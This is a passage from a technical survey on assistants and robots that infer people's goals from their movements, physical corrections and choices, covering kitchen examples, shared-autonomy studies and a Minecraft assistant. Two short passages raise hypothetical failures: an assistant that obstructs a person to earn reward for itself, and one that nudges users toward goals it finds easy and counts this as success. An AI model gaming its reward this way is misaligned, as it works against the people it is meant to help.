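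The participants communicated through sound. With four keys at 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm, they held the more distant keys down for longer, although when alone they had held the farthest key for the shortest time. About 77% described this as a deliberate strategy. For most of the keys, they also raised their hands higher than when alone, even though they knew their partner could not see them. The researchers attribute the extra height to a general effect of cooperating. Extra height may therefore show only that a person is working with somebody. The cooperative trials always came after the solo ones, so practice or fatigue could also have contributed.

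People agreed less when the keys were equally far away in four different directions. About 48% ordered them like lines of text, from top left to bottom right, and held each key a little longer than the one before. Another 15% went clockwise and 9% anticlockwise. Duration has an obvious match with distance but not with direction, so people had to invent a code, and an observer would have to learn which one they had chosen.

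Partners can learn from each other's movements over time. *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions* (Candidi, Curioni and colleagues, 2015) found that leaders adjusted their signals based on their past interactions with a partner, and that signalling improved the pair's later performance. An assistant that keeps no record of past reaches would miss these adjustments.

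### Whether a first movement reveals a later goal

In these experiments, the signal was about the movement in progress. But a cook often makes one movement to prepare for another, such as picking up a jar to put it on a near or far shelf. The first movement can reveal something about the second even when the cook isn't signalling. For example, people reach for an object faster when they are about to move it far away than when they are about to move it nearby.

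*Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether observers can use an exaggerated form of this cue. Fifty people watched animations of a box sliding at different speeds. They were told that an earlier participant had moved the box in ways meant to help others guess whether it was going to a near or a far target, both hidden. For half the viewers, the box slid directly to the target. For the others, it stopped midway, disappeared, and reappeared at the target.

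When the box slid directly, viewers strongly favoured the natural interpretation that a fast movement means a far target. When it stopped midway, each viewer still tended to apply one rule consistently, but about half used the opposite rule. Exaggerating the speeds made viewers more consistent, but they still disagreed with one another. A second group of 49 could tell the fast movements from the slow ones, so the disagreement was not due to differences too small to see.

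In a third experiment with 100 people, viewers who first watched the box slide directly to its target were more likely to apply the natural rule when the box later stopped midway, at least for exaggerated movements. One group that began with the interrupted version also favoured the natural rule, but another group that saw the same thing did not, so the preference is evidently weak enough to vary between small groups.

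The follow-up, *Communicative modulations of early action components support the prediction of distal goals* (Dockendorff, Schmitz and colleagues, 2024), separated speed from duration in three experiments with 50 people each. Viewers who saw the box slide to the midpoint usually took a fast slide to mean the far target. Others saw it vanish and then reappear at the midpoint, so they knew only how long the movement had taken. With the most exaggerated durations, 10 of these viewers took a short movement to mean the far target and 13 took it to mean the near one. One viewer reasoned that a movement that took longer must stand for a longer journey.

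In the second experiment, the box slid to the midpoint and then jumped to the target, much as it had in 2023. This time 19 viewers used the natural rule and six reversed it. In the third, the box first slid away from the targets. Viewers still favoured the natural rule if they expected it to slide back, but showed no clear preference if they expected it to jump.

These results suggest that an assistant should treat the speed of a first movement as weak evidence of a later goal, and as even weaker evidence if the two movements go in different directions. The experiments tested only how people interpret movements, but the researchers also asked how they would signal a goal themselves. Most described varying the speed, though they did not all match speeds to goals in the same way, and one person would have used a single jerk for near and two for far. An assistant that works with the same cook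 every day could learn that person's rule by watching where the jar ends up.

### Predictable and legible reaches

An assistant needs a formula to turn part of a hand's path into a belief about the person's goal. Roboticists developed a suitable one for the opposite purpose, to help people infer a robot's goal from its movement. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that designers often confuse, even though improving one can make the other worse. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

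Suppose a hand has travelled from its start S along a path ξ to its current position Q. The probability that it is heading for target G is:

P(G | ξ) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C(ξ) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C(ξ) is the effort spent on the path so far, measured, for example, by its length. V_G(Q) is the least effort needed to reach target G from the current position, and V_G(S) is the least effort needed to reach it from the start. P(G) is the prior, and Z rescales the results. The formula compares the path the person seems to be taking with the most efficient path to each target, and gives more weight to targets for which the person would have wasted less effort.

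Two cups are 28 cm apart, each 50 cm from a cook's hand. At first, each is equally likely to be the cup the cook wants, and the cook loses one point for every 5 cm of movement. The cook wants the right-hand cup and either reaches straight for it or swings out to the right on the way.

| After 25 cm of movement | Straight reach | Exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to the right cup | 25 cm | 28 cm |
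| Distance left to the left cup | 32 cm | 40 cm |
| Progress towards the right cup | 25 cm | 22 cm |
| Progress towards the left cup | 18 cm | 10 cm |
| Belief in the right cup | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The path so far counts equally for both cups, so it cancels out and only the progress towards each cup matters. With the straight reach, the hand has made 7 cm more progress towards the right cup than towards the left. That difference is worth 1.4 points, which makes the right cup exp(1.4), or about four, times as likely. The exaggerated reach makes slightly less progress towards the right cup but much less towards the left, so the gap grows to 12 cm and the right cup becomes 11 times as likely. After only 10 cm of movement, the belief that the cook wants the right cup is already higher for the exaggerated reach, at 0.69 compared with 0.59 for the straight one.

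The exaggerated reach is 53 cm long, while the straight one is 50 cm. An observer who knew the cook wanted the right cup would consider the exaggerated reach only exp(−3/5) ≈ 0.55 times as probable as the straight one. It is therefore less predictable, though more legible.

This is a literal reading, since the formula models the swing as a small inefficiency rather than a message. The assistant still benefits, as the IRL algorithm did with the coloured tiles.

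#### Too much exaggeration

In Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, the same formula became a way to plan a robot's movements. The planner gives each path a score:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A path's score is the weighted average of the probability that an observer would give to the right target during the movement. The weight f(t) is larger near the start, so a path scores higher if it reveals the target early. The planner begins with the most predictable path and bends it a little at a time in whatever direction raises the score.

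With two targets, the planner could keep raising the score by swinging the path further out. In an online study with 297 usable responses, people watched one of seven versions of a dot moving towards one of two targets and stopped the video as soon as they felt sure which target it was heading for. Moderate exaggeration helped them significantly, but larger exaggerations brought no further gain. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were less confident after the most extreme version than after the moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was going to neither target. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient a legible path may be.

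An assistant reading a person's hand needs a similar limit. Suppose the cook's hand ends up level with the two cups but a metre to the right of the right-hand one. It is still 28 cm closer to the right cup than to the left, so the formula gives the right cup a probability of 0.996. A person watching would guess that the cook wanted something else. The assistant can catch this by also checking how much farther the hand travels than it needs to. If the hand goes straight to that point and then returns to the right cup, it travels about 224 cm instead of 50, which is a longer detour than any sensible signal would take.

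### Combining hand, gaze and posture

The formula needs only the position of the hand, which a camera can track, and a list of objects within reach. With each new image, the assistant sees more of the path and can recalculate its belief until the hand arrives. Where people's reaches are not straight, it can replace path length with a cost function fitted to recordings of how they move.

Gaze can provide an earlier cue, because people usually look at an object before they handle it. Suppose that halfway through a reach, a cook is three times as likely to be looking at the cup they want as at the other one. The straight reach alone makes the right cup four times as likely to be the target as the other. If the cook is also looking at the right cup, and the two cues are independent given the target, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and the agent's belief that it is the target rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

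The cues are often not independent. People also look at things they want to avoid or at the person they are working with. Cheng, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions*, note that researchers know much less about how gaze and hand movements fit together when one person has to take account of another's actions. They recorded both in a tabletop game in which two players took turns leading and following, and the leader moved objects from place to place. A gaze model based on people working alone may not work for a cook who keeps glancing at the robot.

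In a handover, the robot has to work out whether the person is offering an object or just moving it. Speed can help here too, as Pezzulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people slowed their hands more gradually when giving an object to someone than when placing it without a partner. A cook who holds out a bowl, keeps the arm extended and looks at the robot's gripper is probably offering the bowl. But any one of these cues could have another explanation. The cook may keep the arm extended while waiting for space on the counter, for example, so the robot should not pull on the bowl until several cues suggest an offer.

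### Movements that only look like signals

An obstacle can produce the same path as a signal, so an assistant needs a map of the counter as well as a model of the person. Suppose a stack of pans stands in front of both cups, and the shortest way round to either cup is to the left. A cook who wants the right cup swings left, and after 25 cm the hand is at the mirror image of the point in the earlier example. An assistant that ignores the pans will give the left cup a probability of 0.92. If it includes them when calculating the shortest paths, the probability will stay at 0.50, because a hand going to either cup would have come this way.

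Habits are harder to allow for because they differ from person to person. Someone with a stiff shoulder may always reach in a wide arc. An assistant could record how each person moves when working alone, as the key-pressing experiment did, and compare later movements with that baseline. But if people raise their hands whenever they cooperate, as the key-pressers did, the assistant will still mistake some ordinary movements for signals.

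Some exaggerated movements are meant for somebody else. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) distinguishes movements that inform an observer, movements that help partners keep in time, and movements that create an effect for an audience. A cook who pours oil from high up may be entertaining the guests. In sport, players also exaggerate movements to mislead their opponents, and experienced players are better at detecting this. An assistant in a shared kitchen can usually rule out deception, but it still has to consider whether a movement is meant to entertain.

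### Learning from a push

When the robot itself makes the wrong movement, the person can take hold of its arm and change it. The robot then has two paths to compare, the one it had planned and the one the person pushed it towards. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, turned this comparison into a rule for updating the robot's estimate of what the person wants:

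θ_new = θ_old + α · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

θ is the robot's estimate of the person's feature weights. ξ_R is the path the robot had planned and ξ_H is the corrected path. Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned one, the weight of that feature goes up, and if it has less, the weight goes down.

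A push affects the arm at only one moment, so the robot must infer what the person wants for the rest of the path. It bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and the change fades out on either side of the push. It then updates the weights, plans a new path with them and continues the task.

The rule comes from applying the Boltzmann model to whole paths. The robot also assumes that people avoid unnecessary effort and that the true weights are probably close to its current estimate. Under these assumptions, the rule gives approximately the most probable new weights.

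Suppose a robot is carrying a mug 40 cm above a tabletop and keeping it level. It has learned that tilting is bad but has not learned a preference about height. The person pushes the arm down, which lowers the mug's average height along the path to 25 cm but also tilts it by 5 degrees. The calculations in the table use α = 0.4, with height in tens of centimetres and tilt in tens of degrees.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
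|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

With the old weights, the planned path scored 0 and the corrected path −0.5, so the robot had no reason to change its plan. With the new weights, they score −2.4 and −1.9, so the robot now chooses to carry the mug lower, as the person wanted.

Bajcsy and colleagues compared this method with a conventional controller, which does not learn from pushes. Ten people corrected a robot arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, moving closer to the table, and not passing over a laptop. When the robot learned from their pushes, they used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing. They also felt that it understood their preferences better. But the researchers had chosen each fault in advance, and the robot already had a feature that described it.

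### Corrections the person did not intend

In the mug example, the push also lowered the weight the robot gives to avoiding tilt. After five pushes with the same accidental tilt, that weight would reach zero and the robot would no longer try to avoid spilling the coffee.

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot estimates which one, updates that feature's weight and leaves the others alone. In the example, it would change the weight on height to −0.6 and keep the weight on tilt at −1.0. In their user study, people taught the robot better this way than when it updated all the weights at once, especially if several features needed correcting. However, someone who wants the mug both lower and tilted has to push at least twice. The features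 also need comparable scales, because otherwise a change of 5 degrees could count as larger than a change of 15 cm just because of the units.

Corrections are harder to learn from when the robot has no feature for what the person is correcting. Suppose the person pushes the mug away from an open recipe book, but the robot's only features are height, tilt and distance from the person. The rule will still change some of these features' weights. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot first checks how well any combination of its features could explain the push. If the push looks like wasted effort under every combination, the robot treats the person as less reliable for that correction, much like lowering β, and learns little from it. This prevents the robot from learning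 something false, but it will still carry the mug over the book next time.

The same check gives some protection against accidental contact, because someone who brushes against the arm while reaching for the salt will often push it in a direction that no likely preference explains. It doesn't help when an accident resembles a sensible correction, such as a bump that moves the arm away from the laptop. The robot could then wait for a second push in the same direction before changing its plans for later tasks. People who can speak may also explain what a push was for. Physical corrections also include removing a misplaced block.

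### Carrying something together

When two people carry a table, either can push it slightly to show where they want to put it down. The table transmits the signal, so neither has to look at the other. Dockendorff and colleagues give the example of two people carrying a sofa, where the one walking forwards lifts it higher than necessary to warn the one walking backwards about a staircase.

A robot that carries one end of an object continuously receives signals about what the person at the other end wants, but its own actions also affect those signals. Suppose the person pulls a tray to the right and the robot pulls equally hard to the left. The tray goes straight ahead. If the robot learns only from the path, it will infer that the person wanted to go straight. To infer what the person was trying to do, it has to subtract the effect of its own actions.

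*Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (Van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) presents a method for partners who decide and act independently. The robot learns a model of both what the person intends to do next and how they prefer to do it. It needs both because the same pull can mean "put it on the other table" or "go round the chair on this side". The robot starts with a general model of the task and adjusts it to the individual by combining planning with inverse reinforcement learning.

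The researchers compared their method with a robot that imitated the person and with one that used a standard form of IRL, in simulation and with people working alongside a real robot arm. Their robot could adapt to a partner within a few attempts. That speed depends on the general model being roughly right from the start, so the designer still has to know in advance the possible destinations and which kinds of preference matter.

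## Helping before the goal is certain

An assistant that watches a person's choices, movements and corrections often has to decide what to do while several goals are still possible. If it acts too early, the person may have to undo its work. If it waits until only one goal remains, the person may already have done most of the task alone.

### When to act and when to wait

Suppose a right move gains 1, a wrong move loses c, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If a move is right with probability p, making it gains p − c(1 − p) on average. The assistant should therefore act only if

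p > c / (1 + c)

In the sandwich-or-soup task, after the cook's first slice of bread, the robot estimated a 0.60 probability that the cook was making a sandwich. The table shows whether the robot should then fetch the second slice, which is needed only for the sandwich.

| Loss from a wrong move (c) | Belief needed to act | Decision at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Act |
| 1 | 0.50 | Act |
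| 2 | 0.67 | Wait |
| 9 | 0.90 | Wait |

The value of c can change from one move to the next. Fetching an unwanted slice only means a trip back to the shelf, but pouring stock over the bread ruins the sandwich. An assistant that uses one threshold for the whole task will be too slow to fetch the slice or too quick to pour the stock.

The rule also assumes that the assistant can wait. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has to place a block on every turn, so it makes the more probable move. Its probability threshold for choosing between the two shapes stays at 0.5, however serious a mistake would be.

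The threshold is less reliable when the belief the assistant compares with it is inaccurate. With β = 5, a single tomato picked up by mistake raised the robot's belief that the goal was soup to 0.99. At that belief, the robot would act under the rule even if a wrong move did 50 times as much harm as a right move did good. A designer who doubts the human model can raise the threshold or lower β.

Waiting can also be worth more than zero, because the person's next action may reveal their goal. Suppose c = 1 and the robot can make one more move, either now or after the cook's next action. Fetching bread now gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A cook making a sandwich will next choose meat or bread, and one making soup will choose meat or tomato, each with probability 1/2. There is a 50% chance that the cook chooses bread or tomato, which identifies the meal and lets the robot gain 1 by making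 the right move. If the cook chooses meat, the probability of a sandwich stays at 0.60 and fetching bread still gains 0.2 on average. Waiting therefore gains 0.6 on average, so the robot should act at once only if the delay would reduce that gain by more than 0.4.

### Steps that several goals share

In the rule, p is the probability that the move is right, which can be much higher than the probability of any one goal. In Ghose and colleagues' kitchen, each of the 30 meals starts with a probability of about 3%, but 15 of them (every oatmeal, salad and stew) need salt. If the person fetches lettuce, only the seven salads and four stews remain. No meal has a probability much above 9%, yet the robot can safely fetch salt, onion, tomato or cucumber, because all 11 meals need them.

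*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. In one task, people used the arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. A common type of assistant waits until it is confident which bite the person wants. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach that confidence, and it helped for only 31% of the time. The paper's assistant started helping before it was confident, by turning the fork the right way and moving it towards all three bites.

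Their method chooses the action a with the highest average value across the possible goals:

a* = the a that maximises Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a)

b(g) is the assistant's belief in goal g. Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s if the assistant learned straight afterwards that the goal was g. When two objects are both some way ahead of the arm, moving forward has a high value for each of them, so the assistant moves even if its belief is evenly split. When the hand is directly between the objects, a move towards one is a move away from the other, and the assistant does nothing until the person's steering favours one.

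Ten people with experience in robotics tried both types of assistant on a simple grasping task. With the one that helped from the start, they finished significantly faster and used the joystick significantly less, but felt significantly less in control. They leaned towards preferring the assistant that waited, though not significantly. Some spent part of the task steering against the help, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". In the harder feeding task, 23 people were again faster with early help than with the assistant that waited, and this time they preferred it. So people may accept some loss of control if the task is difficult enough.

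Javdani and colleagues also tested the method when the robot worked beside the person instead of sharing control of an arm. The person wrapped boxes while the robot stamped different ones. People spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot when it helped before it was certain of their goal. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that waited until it was confident could then use a better motion planner and move faster.

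Household chores share less obvious steps, such as fetching plates before it is clear who is coming to dinner. *NOPA* (2023) describes an assistant for a simulated home. The assistant looks for useful subgoals among the possible final goals and the states on the way to them. It significantly outperformed the alternatives both when a planning program played the resident and when people did.

### Making the person's next action more informative

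Javdani and colleagues' formula assumes the goal will become known after the next step, whatever the assistant does. This makes the calculation fast and keeps the assistant from getting in the way just to learn something. But when two steps are equally useful, the assistant has no reason to prefer the one that would lead the person to reveal the goal.

In the sandwich-or-soup task, both meals still need meat after the cook has fetched one slice of bread. If the robot fetches the meat, a sandwich needs only bread and a soup needs only tomatoes, so a perfectly rational cook's next action will identify the meal. If the robot waits, that action has only a 50% chance of identifying it. Fetching the meat is therefore better than waiting at any value of c, because it helps with either meal and makes the cook's next action more informative.

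Ghose and colleagues built a planner around this idea. They call a situation a critical decision point if people with different goals would do different things next. To find one, the robot adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here s is the situation, H is the history of actions, and π_i gives the probability of each next action for a person with goal i. D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. It could be the total variation distance, which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no action has a positive probability in both. In the sandwich example, M is 0.5 if the robot waits and 1 if it fetches the meat.

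The robot then plans its move as follows:

1. It builds a tree of possible futures, alternating its own actions with likely responses from the person.
2. It scores each future for how well the robot's steps fit the possible recipes and how much the person's next action would reveal.
3. It takes the first step towards the future with the best combined score.
4. It watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again.

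In one example, the robot thinks the person wants either a parfait or oatmeal. It fetches a spoon, which suits both. The person then has to choose between sugar and salt. Choosing sugar reveals that the meal is the parfait, so the robot fetches a glass. Because the robot does the steps that many recipes share, the person is left with the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

Ghose and colleagues found that a method focused on gaining information took many wrong actions because it gave too little weight to whether they suited the person's goal. Their planner identified goals earlier and more accurately than the methods they compared it with. However, the simulated cooks followed the same recipe structures that the researchers had used to generate 300,000 training sequences for the robot's goal predictor. Even then, the predictor was right only about 84% of the time on sequences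 it had not seen, because so many recipes overlap. Goals would be harder to predict for real cooks who depart from those structures.

People may also notice what the robot is doing. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes robots that balance gaining information about a person's reward function against the reward itself, and warns that people act differently when they know a robot is trying to learn from them. A cook who sees the robot stop just short of the sugar and the salt may treat the pause as a question and answer it deliberately. The robot then has more reason than before the pause to interpret the cook's response pragmatically, as a deliberate signal.

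### When the goal changes partway through

Javdani and colleagues, like Ghose and colleagues, assume that the goal stays fixed during the task. An assistant that relies on this assumption is slow to notice when the goal changes, because it treats all earlier actions as evidence about the current goal.

Suppose a cook is making either soup or a sandwich, and each action is four times as likely under one meal as under the other. The cook takes five actions that point to soup, then finds that the stock has gone off and starts making a sandwich. An assistant that began with even odds and assumes the goal never changes will be 99.9% sure of soup when the cook switches. It will then need five actions that point to the sandwich to return to even odds, and a sixth to favour the sandwich.

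A simple remedy is to allow a small chance ε that the goal has changed before each action. With two possible goals, the assistant adjusts its belief b in the soup before applying Bayes' rule:

b_adjusted = (1 − ε) · b + ε · (1 − b)

With ε = 0.05, the same five actions raise the belief in soup to 0.98. That belief falls to 0.78 after the first action towards the sandwich and to 0.43 after the second, so the assistant revises its guess four actions sooner.

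The drawback is that the assistant can never become completely confident. With these numbers, its belief levels off at about 0.983 however long the cook keeps making soup. By the threshold rule, it would then refuse any move that would do more than about 57 times as much harm if wrong as good if right. This caution may be appropriate for an irreversible step, but it withholds useful help from a cook who never changes plans.

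A person may also change goals because of what the assistant does. Javdani and colleagues describe earlier research that modeled each user's "adaptability", meaning how likely they were to switch goals in response to the robot's help, and had the robot learn it during the task. A cook who wanted soup may accept a salad because the robot has already chopped half of it, and the robot's guess would then look right. An assistant that counts such cases as successes may learn to start early on whatever is easiest for it to make.

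### What theory guarantees over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the person's preference can change from one round to the next. The assistant learns the reward for the pair of actions the players took, but not what any other response would have earned.

The researchers measure success by regret, which compares the players with the best fixed pair of strategies that anyone could have chosen after seeing all T rounds:

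Regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned)

With their learning rules, the average regret per round falls towards zero or below as the game goes on, for α = 1 − 1/e, the share of about 63% described in an earlier section.

The first difficulty is that there are far too many strategies to compare one by one. With 30 possible meals and four actions for each player, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. The researchers avoid this by treating an assistant's strategy as a set of paired actions, such as "the person holds up kale, the assistant fetches a pan". The person will use whichever pair in the set best suits their preference, so adding a pair helps less when the set already contains good ones. Efficient approximate methods exist for problems with these diminishing returns.

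The players also have to reach compatible strategies without agreeing on them beforehand. In the solution, the person rarely changes how they signal, and the assistant adapts quickly to each change. The assistant keeps a separate learning record for each action the person can take. It can use a standard learning method and needs to know little about the game beyond its own actions and the rewards.

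The bound on total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring slower-growing terms, so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person communicate a new strategy through a sequence of actions, the bound grows only with the square root of T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. No method can improve on this square-root rate by more than logarithmic factors.

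Besides requiring the person to follow a learning rule, the guarantees require the assistant to see the reward after every round, which a busy cook is unlikely to provide. Preferences may change at any time, but their whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The cook who settles for salad because the robot has started one breaks this condition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited when preferences can respond to earlier rounds. They leave open the case of a long task with one fixed preference, which most kitchen assistants face.

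### Learning to help by practice

An assistant can also learn to help by practising with a simulated person. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two neural networks together in a small grid world. One was told which of two kinds of object to collect, and the other had to infer this by observing the first. Both gained 1 point for each right object and lost 1 point for each wrong one.

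The assistant learned to gather information without specific instruction. When it could see only one square around itself, it followed its partner until the partner's choice revealed the goal. In another version, it moved into the partner's view next to an object, and the partner stepped closer only if the object should be collected.

Ten people then took the partner's place in a fruit-collecting version. They scored significantly more with an assistant (4.2 points per game) than alone (3.8). In 12% of games, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. In the other games, the average was 4.7, statistically the same as with the artificial partner. The assistants therefore worked well enough with people but sometimes misread them, because they had learned to interpret another network's habits.

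AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, also learned by practising with a simulated person, but on a much larger task. Minecraft is a video game in which players place and break cubic blocks. The building area has 1,100 locations (11 by 10 by 10), each of which can hold one of nine materials or air. The person can see the plan of the house, but the assistant cannot. Both can move, place or break a block, or do nothing, and neither can send words. The plans come from houses that earlier players built, and the researchers kept some aside for testing.

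A placement or removal that brings the building closer to the plan earns 1 point, and one that takes it further away loses 1. Some useful jobs need little knowledge of the plan. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. Adding decorations requires much more specific information.

#### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a network's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. PPO could easily build a house if it knew the plan. When it had to help a simulated person without knowing the plan, it contributed 0% of the house. The simulated person took about 200 placing and breaking actions with or without PPO's assistance.

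The threshold rule helps explain this. A wrong block loses as many points as a right one gains, so placing a block raises the expected score only if it is right more than half the time. An untrained network is wrong far more often than that, so early in training the assistant mainly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points, and it stops. To do better, it would have to learn to predict the house and to act on those predictions at the same time. This is hard to learn from the reward, because much of it depends on what the person does, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

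Laidlaw and colleagues tried removing the network's memory, rewarding it only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for correct blocks. With all three changes, the assistant built about 7% of the house, and the simulated person's actions fell to 191.

Rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it places itself could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from building so that it can place those blocks. In a kitchen, an assistant with this kind of reward could learn to block the person's way to the fridge. A shared reward avoids this problem because the assistant earns the same points whoever places a block.

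#### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate exactly what each move will do, but an assistant does not know what the person will do next or which blocks will earn points. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network with four outputs to fill in what is missing:

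- **Policy:** which actions look promising for the assistant.
- **Value:** how much reward the team is likely to earn from this point on.
- **Goal:** how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house.
- **Human action:** what the person is likely to do next.

The network's goal output keeps the problem manageable by giving a probability to each of 10 block types at each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 probabilities, rather than one to each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. This is enough to estimate the reward for an action, because the reward for a block depends only on what belongs in that location. If the network gives oak a probability of 0.7 in an empty space, placing oak there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average.

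The assistant uses the four outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of possible futures:

1. It picks an action for itself, favouring those that have scored well in the search so far, those the policy output recommends, and those it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out how the building would look after both actions and estimates the reward from the goal output.
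4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a future it has not yet considered, and uses the value output to estimate what would follow.
5. It passes the result back along the path, updating the average score of each action it chose.

After many such simulations, the assistant favours the actions that the search selected most often. The search can also account for the benefit of waiting. When it simulates the person placing a block, it updates the goal probabilities as if the assistant had observed the placement, so later steps in the simulation can use the new information.

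During training, the policy output learns to match the search's choices, and the value output learns to predict the rewards that follow. The goal output learns from the actual house, and the output that predicts the person's actions learns from what the simulated person actually did. A penalty stops the goal output from changing too much to fit the latest houses. Without memory, the assistant could no longer combine evidence from earlier actions, so its contribution fell to about zero.

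Working with the same simulated person that PPO had failed to help, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off the search during testing and used only the policy output. The search was therefore useful mainly during training, and a trained assistant could respond quickly without it.

#### Choosing a simulated person

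An assistant trained this way will learn the habits of the human model it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three types. Reward-based models learn to build the house efficiently, and one of them approximates the Boltzmann model. Imitation models learn from recordings of 18 building sessions by five players. An experienced player acted as assistant in half of the sessions. Combined models search for rewarding actions but favour those to which the imitation model gives a high probability.

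The table shows the most accurate imitation and combined models alongside the two reward-based ones. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, which is lower when a model gave those actions higher probabilities.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
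| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Combined | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

In natural-log units, which such networks usually use, an error of 1.98 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 1 in 7, and an error of 12.23 means about 1 in 200,000. The reward-based models also built more than twice as much as people in the first five minutes. The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated and led it into situations the recordings did not cover. The combined model predicted actions almost as accurately and built at close to human speed.

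The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Combined models produced the best assistants overall, and reward-based models the worst. The model that best predicted the next action was therefore not the best one for training an assistant, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning against judging a human model by its predictions alone. The result also suggests that the Boltzmann model, though convenient in a small kitchen, can represent people poorly in a long task with thousands of possible actions.

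#### Comparison with other ways of training

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions to predict a person's next action without seeing the plan. It acted only when it was confident, much like software that completes a programmer's code. The fine-tuned assistant started from the pretrained one and learned to copy an experienced human helper. The researchers did not test training from human ratings, because a single step such as moving left is hard to judge.

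The next table gives the results with the combined model as the simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero cut the person's work by 27%, while the other two assistants cut it by about 2%. A good helper often needs to do something the person was not about to do, so predicting the person's next action is not enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned assistant, because it had only nine recorded sessions of a human helper to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated person as often as it needed. AssistanceZero also trained with the same human model that the researchers used for this test.

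### The test with real players

In the human study, sixteen people each built one house five times, first as practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player who could not see the plan. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour any of them, and told participants nothing about the assistants.

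An earlier section gave the average helpfulness ratings out of 5, and the table adds their confidence intervals.

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

The players took significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help, but the drop from 245 to 179 comes from the simulated person, so it does not estimate how much work the assistant saved the players. Taking fewer actions also does not show that they finished sooner.

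The study leaves out several difficulties that a household assistant would face. Participants could see a plan of the house inside the game and had built it at least once before, so none of them were undecided or had a reason to change goals. Blocks were unlimited, and a player could remove a wrong one with a single action. The results do not show whether an assistant trained this way would be careful enough when a mistake does much more harm than a right move does good. All the houses came from one collection, and the study did not test the assistant on a very different kind of building.

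Players especially liked how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, the assistant built the walls of a house too high, the player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. The researchers had not programmed a rule for responding to corrections. A removed block is direct evidence about only one location, but the network had seen many houses during training and could use that one action to revise its prediction for the rest of the wall.

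## Using language and vision models to interpret actions

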